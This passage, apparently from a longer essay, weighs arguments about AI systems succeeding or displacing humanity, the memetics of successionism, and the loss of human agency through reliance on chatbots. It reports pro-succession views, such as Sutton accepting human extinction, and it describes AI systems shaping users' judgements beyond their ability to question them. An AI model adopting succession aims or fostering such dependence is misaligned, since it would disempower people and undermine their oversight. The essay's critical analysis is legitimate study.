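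Robin Hanson argues in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that human descendants would also come to hold values that would shock their ancestors, and that each generation already hands over power to the next. In his view, people who accept this should not find AI descendants especially horrifying just because they are machines.

Utilitarians can favour succession by AI without seeing AI systems as humanity's heirs, because they count happiness equally no matter whose it is. If AI systems could turn electricity into far more happiness than people can get from the same resources, the greatest total might come from a world without people. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), which attacks this reasoning, cites a compromise that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss, in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and people get 0.01%. If digital minds made the economy a million times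 larger, people would share a hundred times today's output, but this would still be an extreme form of relative disempowerment because almost nothing in civilisation would be for them.

The article also reports Andrew Critch's estimates that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's estimates, not survey results. *Suicidal Compassion* also treats utilitarians at AI companies as an "insider threat", partly because of their friendships and marriages, which are poor evidence of what anyone would do. It concedes that possibly none of the people it names favours extinction.

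### Who would inherit, and by what right

The most basic reply to Moravec and Sutton is that humanity's AI successors might not be conscious. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how competition could lead to this. If minds can hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs, as a firm hands over its accounts, the most efficient combination will outcompete the rest, and it may have no experiences at all. The result would be a society full of technical marvels "with nobody there to benefit", which Bostrom compares to a Disneyland without children. Nobody knows how to test for consciousness in machines, so people could wrongly believe their successors were conscious and never find out. The argument also works against utilitarians on their own terms, because a universe of unconscious machines contains no happiness.

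Even conscious successors might care about nothing that people value. This is the main objection of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that humanity should build superintelligence someday, but only after people understand far more about it. Their disagreement with Hanson is therefore factual. His comparison with descendants holds if future machines differ from us roughly as future people would, but human children share a great deal with us through their biology that no machine would share automatically.

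Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable is also open to question. In a Carnegie Council podcast, Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI in Sweden, argues that technology reflects deliberate decisions about what to build. Competition can constrain those decisions, as Hammer Co. discovered, but governments have also limited competition. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good. Few people think it is right to hasten someone's death just because everyone dies eventually.

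Finally, even good successors might have no right to displace living people. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* compares humanity to a forest and says he would happily replace many poorer forests with a better one, though he would keep some of the others for variety. But people, unlike trees, have plans for the future and can refuse to be replaced. Sutton has said that human extinction would be acceptable if people were keeping the universe from being as good as it could be. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Jacobin that such hopes amount to "playing dice with humanity's future", and that building self-interested systems able to overpower people should be a crime.

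Defenders of succession sometimes call a preference for humans "speciesism", a prejudice like racism. The English philosopher Bernard Williams answered a similar charge in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us, and he thought people could still reasonably resist them out of loyalty to humanity. AI Frontiers recommends a related view called Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely they are connected to us. But connection is an unreliable defence of humanity as a whole, because someone may feel closer to an AI companion than to a stranger on another continent. A right not to be displaced would protect the stranger even if no one felt close to her.

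How humanity would end also matters. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of extinction, sorts views on whether extinction would be bad in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025). On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of what people suffer on the way to it, so there would be nothing wrong with a succession in which people freely had fewer children until none were left. On a further-loss view, extinction is also bad because of what would never exist afterwards, and worthy AI successors might make up for some of that. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, and only they have a reason to want people gone even if people could live happily alongside the machines.

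### Why pro-succession ideas spread

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, explains why the belief that AI should succeed humans appeals to people, without first asking whether it is true. People who build advanced AI usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. This conflict is unpleasant, so ideas that relieve it spread. Belief in succession relieves it well because it lets them see themselves as heroes on the winning side of history. Kulveit thinks people build the belief from older ideas, such as contempt for human failings, the fight against prejudice and faith in progress. Chatbots that claim to be conscious may also help it spread.

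Commenters on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that almost any belief has a memetic explanation. Believing in AI risk, for example, may give people the thrill of knowing a momentous secret. Another commenter complained that people mostly adopt such theories to find a scientific-sounding reason why their opponents are wrong.

Explaining why a belief spreads can show that the number of believers is poor evidence for it, but can't show that the belief is false. Suppose a woman gives succession a 10% chance of being right, then learns that an AI engineer she respects believes in it. If such engineers had a 50% chance of believing it when it was right and a 40% chance when it was wrong, she should raise her estimate to about 12%. If Kulveit is correct and they would believe it equally often either way, she should stay at 10%. She should go lower only if she finds a flaw in the argument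 or has a reason to think that engineers believe it more often when it is wrong.

Kulveit replied to the commenters that he does see such flaws. He said that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything on subjects as hard as the foundations of ethics, and that hardly any philosophers accept the forms of successionism he describes. This argument is better than the one about comfort, though it relies on his judgement of the field. His explanation also applies to his own side, because people have evolved to want their children to inherit the world and would want it whether or not they had a good reason.

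### "The death of our humanity"

The introduction to *First Principles and First Values* (2024) distinguishes "the death of humanity", meaning extinction, from "the death of our humanity", in which people survive but technologies of social control undermine choice and the self and trap them in "subhuman forms of life". The book is by David J. Temple, a pseudonym shared by Marc Gafni and Zak Stein, who were joined in this case by Ken Wilber. Temple also holds that value is built into the universe, down to subatomic particles, but the warning about the second kind of death does not depend on that.

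Sharma and colleagues connect Temple's phrase with their own work on chatbots. If people's value judgements and actions were no longer authentically theirs, they might become mere "substrates" through which AI lives. This would be the extreme case of a process whose early stages may be visible in a few conversations. The measured effects described earlier are far less severe.

One difficulty is that nobody's judgements are entirely their own. A girl who grows up in a devout family in Lisbon doesn't choose her language, her religion or her idea of a good meal. If outside influence made a judgement inauthentic, nobody's judgements would be authentic. Influence from a machine can't be enough to make a judgement inauthentic either, since a book recommended by a program may change someone's life for the better.

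A more promising difference is whether people can still step back from an influence and judge it. The girl from Lisbon may meet an atheist at university, argue with her parents and leave the church, or stay for reasons of her own. A man who asks an AI system every evening what to think may also ask it about his doubts when he begins to question its advice. If its answers settle those doubts, he has no independent way to question it. Kant mocked a milder version of this in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), describing people who let a book understand for them and a pastor act as their conscience.

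Closed sects can do the same to their members, so the danger is not unique to AI. But a sect has neighbours who think differently, and some members leave. If a whole society relied on a few similar models, dissenters would be harder to find. People also influence each other, so the girl may change her parents' minds. An AI system that shaped millions of users, none of whom could change it, would lack that check.

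"Death" may still be too strong a word. Sharma and colleagues compare the process to relationships in which people lose themselves for decades, and some people recover from those. Someone who cares only about welfare would see no loss if the man were happy. On the intrinsic view, he has lost almost everything that made his life his own, and his comfort makes him less likely to notice.

### Handing over control by choice

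The views differ less about a handover of control to AI that is voluntary, informed and reversible than about a permanent one.

| View | Handover people can reverse | Permanent handover |
|---|---|---|
| Only welfare matters | Good if it makes people better off | Good if the gain outweighs the risk |
| Agency matters in itself | Fine for work people don't value doing | A real loss, even in comfort |
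| Freedom is the absence of domination | Fine while people can contest and dismiss | Wrong, however kind the AI |
| Persons are ends | Fine if people go on judging for themselves | Wrong, because people give up their standing as ends |
| AI should succeed humanity | A possible first step | Good if the successors are worthy |

Consent would not be enough to justify a permanent handover to AI systems. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified it. Nozick thought a free society should allow such a sale. But his principle lets people sign away only their own freedom, and a majority that handed over the world permanently would also give away the freedom of the minority and of everyone not yet born.

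Kulveit makes a similar point about succession, arguing that people alive today have no right to make extinction-level decisions for all future people, and that succession would likely come about through force or trickery. He allows that people could first become much wiser, individually and together, and that humanity at its best might then choose a handover after reflection. His argument gives people a reason to wait, and they lose little by waiting if the machines will still be available in a century. A utilitarian who expects vast happiness from digital minds would see a much greater loss in the delay, though still a small one beside the risk of creating successors who feel nothing.

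Informed consent would require people to know what the AI system values. Sharma and colleagues propose standard tests that compare the values different models express, so that users can make an informed choice between models. People could use such tests to make a decision for the next few years, but they could hardly learn from them what a system would value after centuries of redesigning itself.

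Reversibility is the most important condition, because people who can take back control have not lost it. They need the practical ability to do so as well as the legal right. Suppose a country let an AI system write its budget for ten years and then held a vote on whether to continue. To be able to take back control, the country would need officials who could still write a budget and voters who could judge the last ten years without relying on the same AI system.
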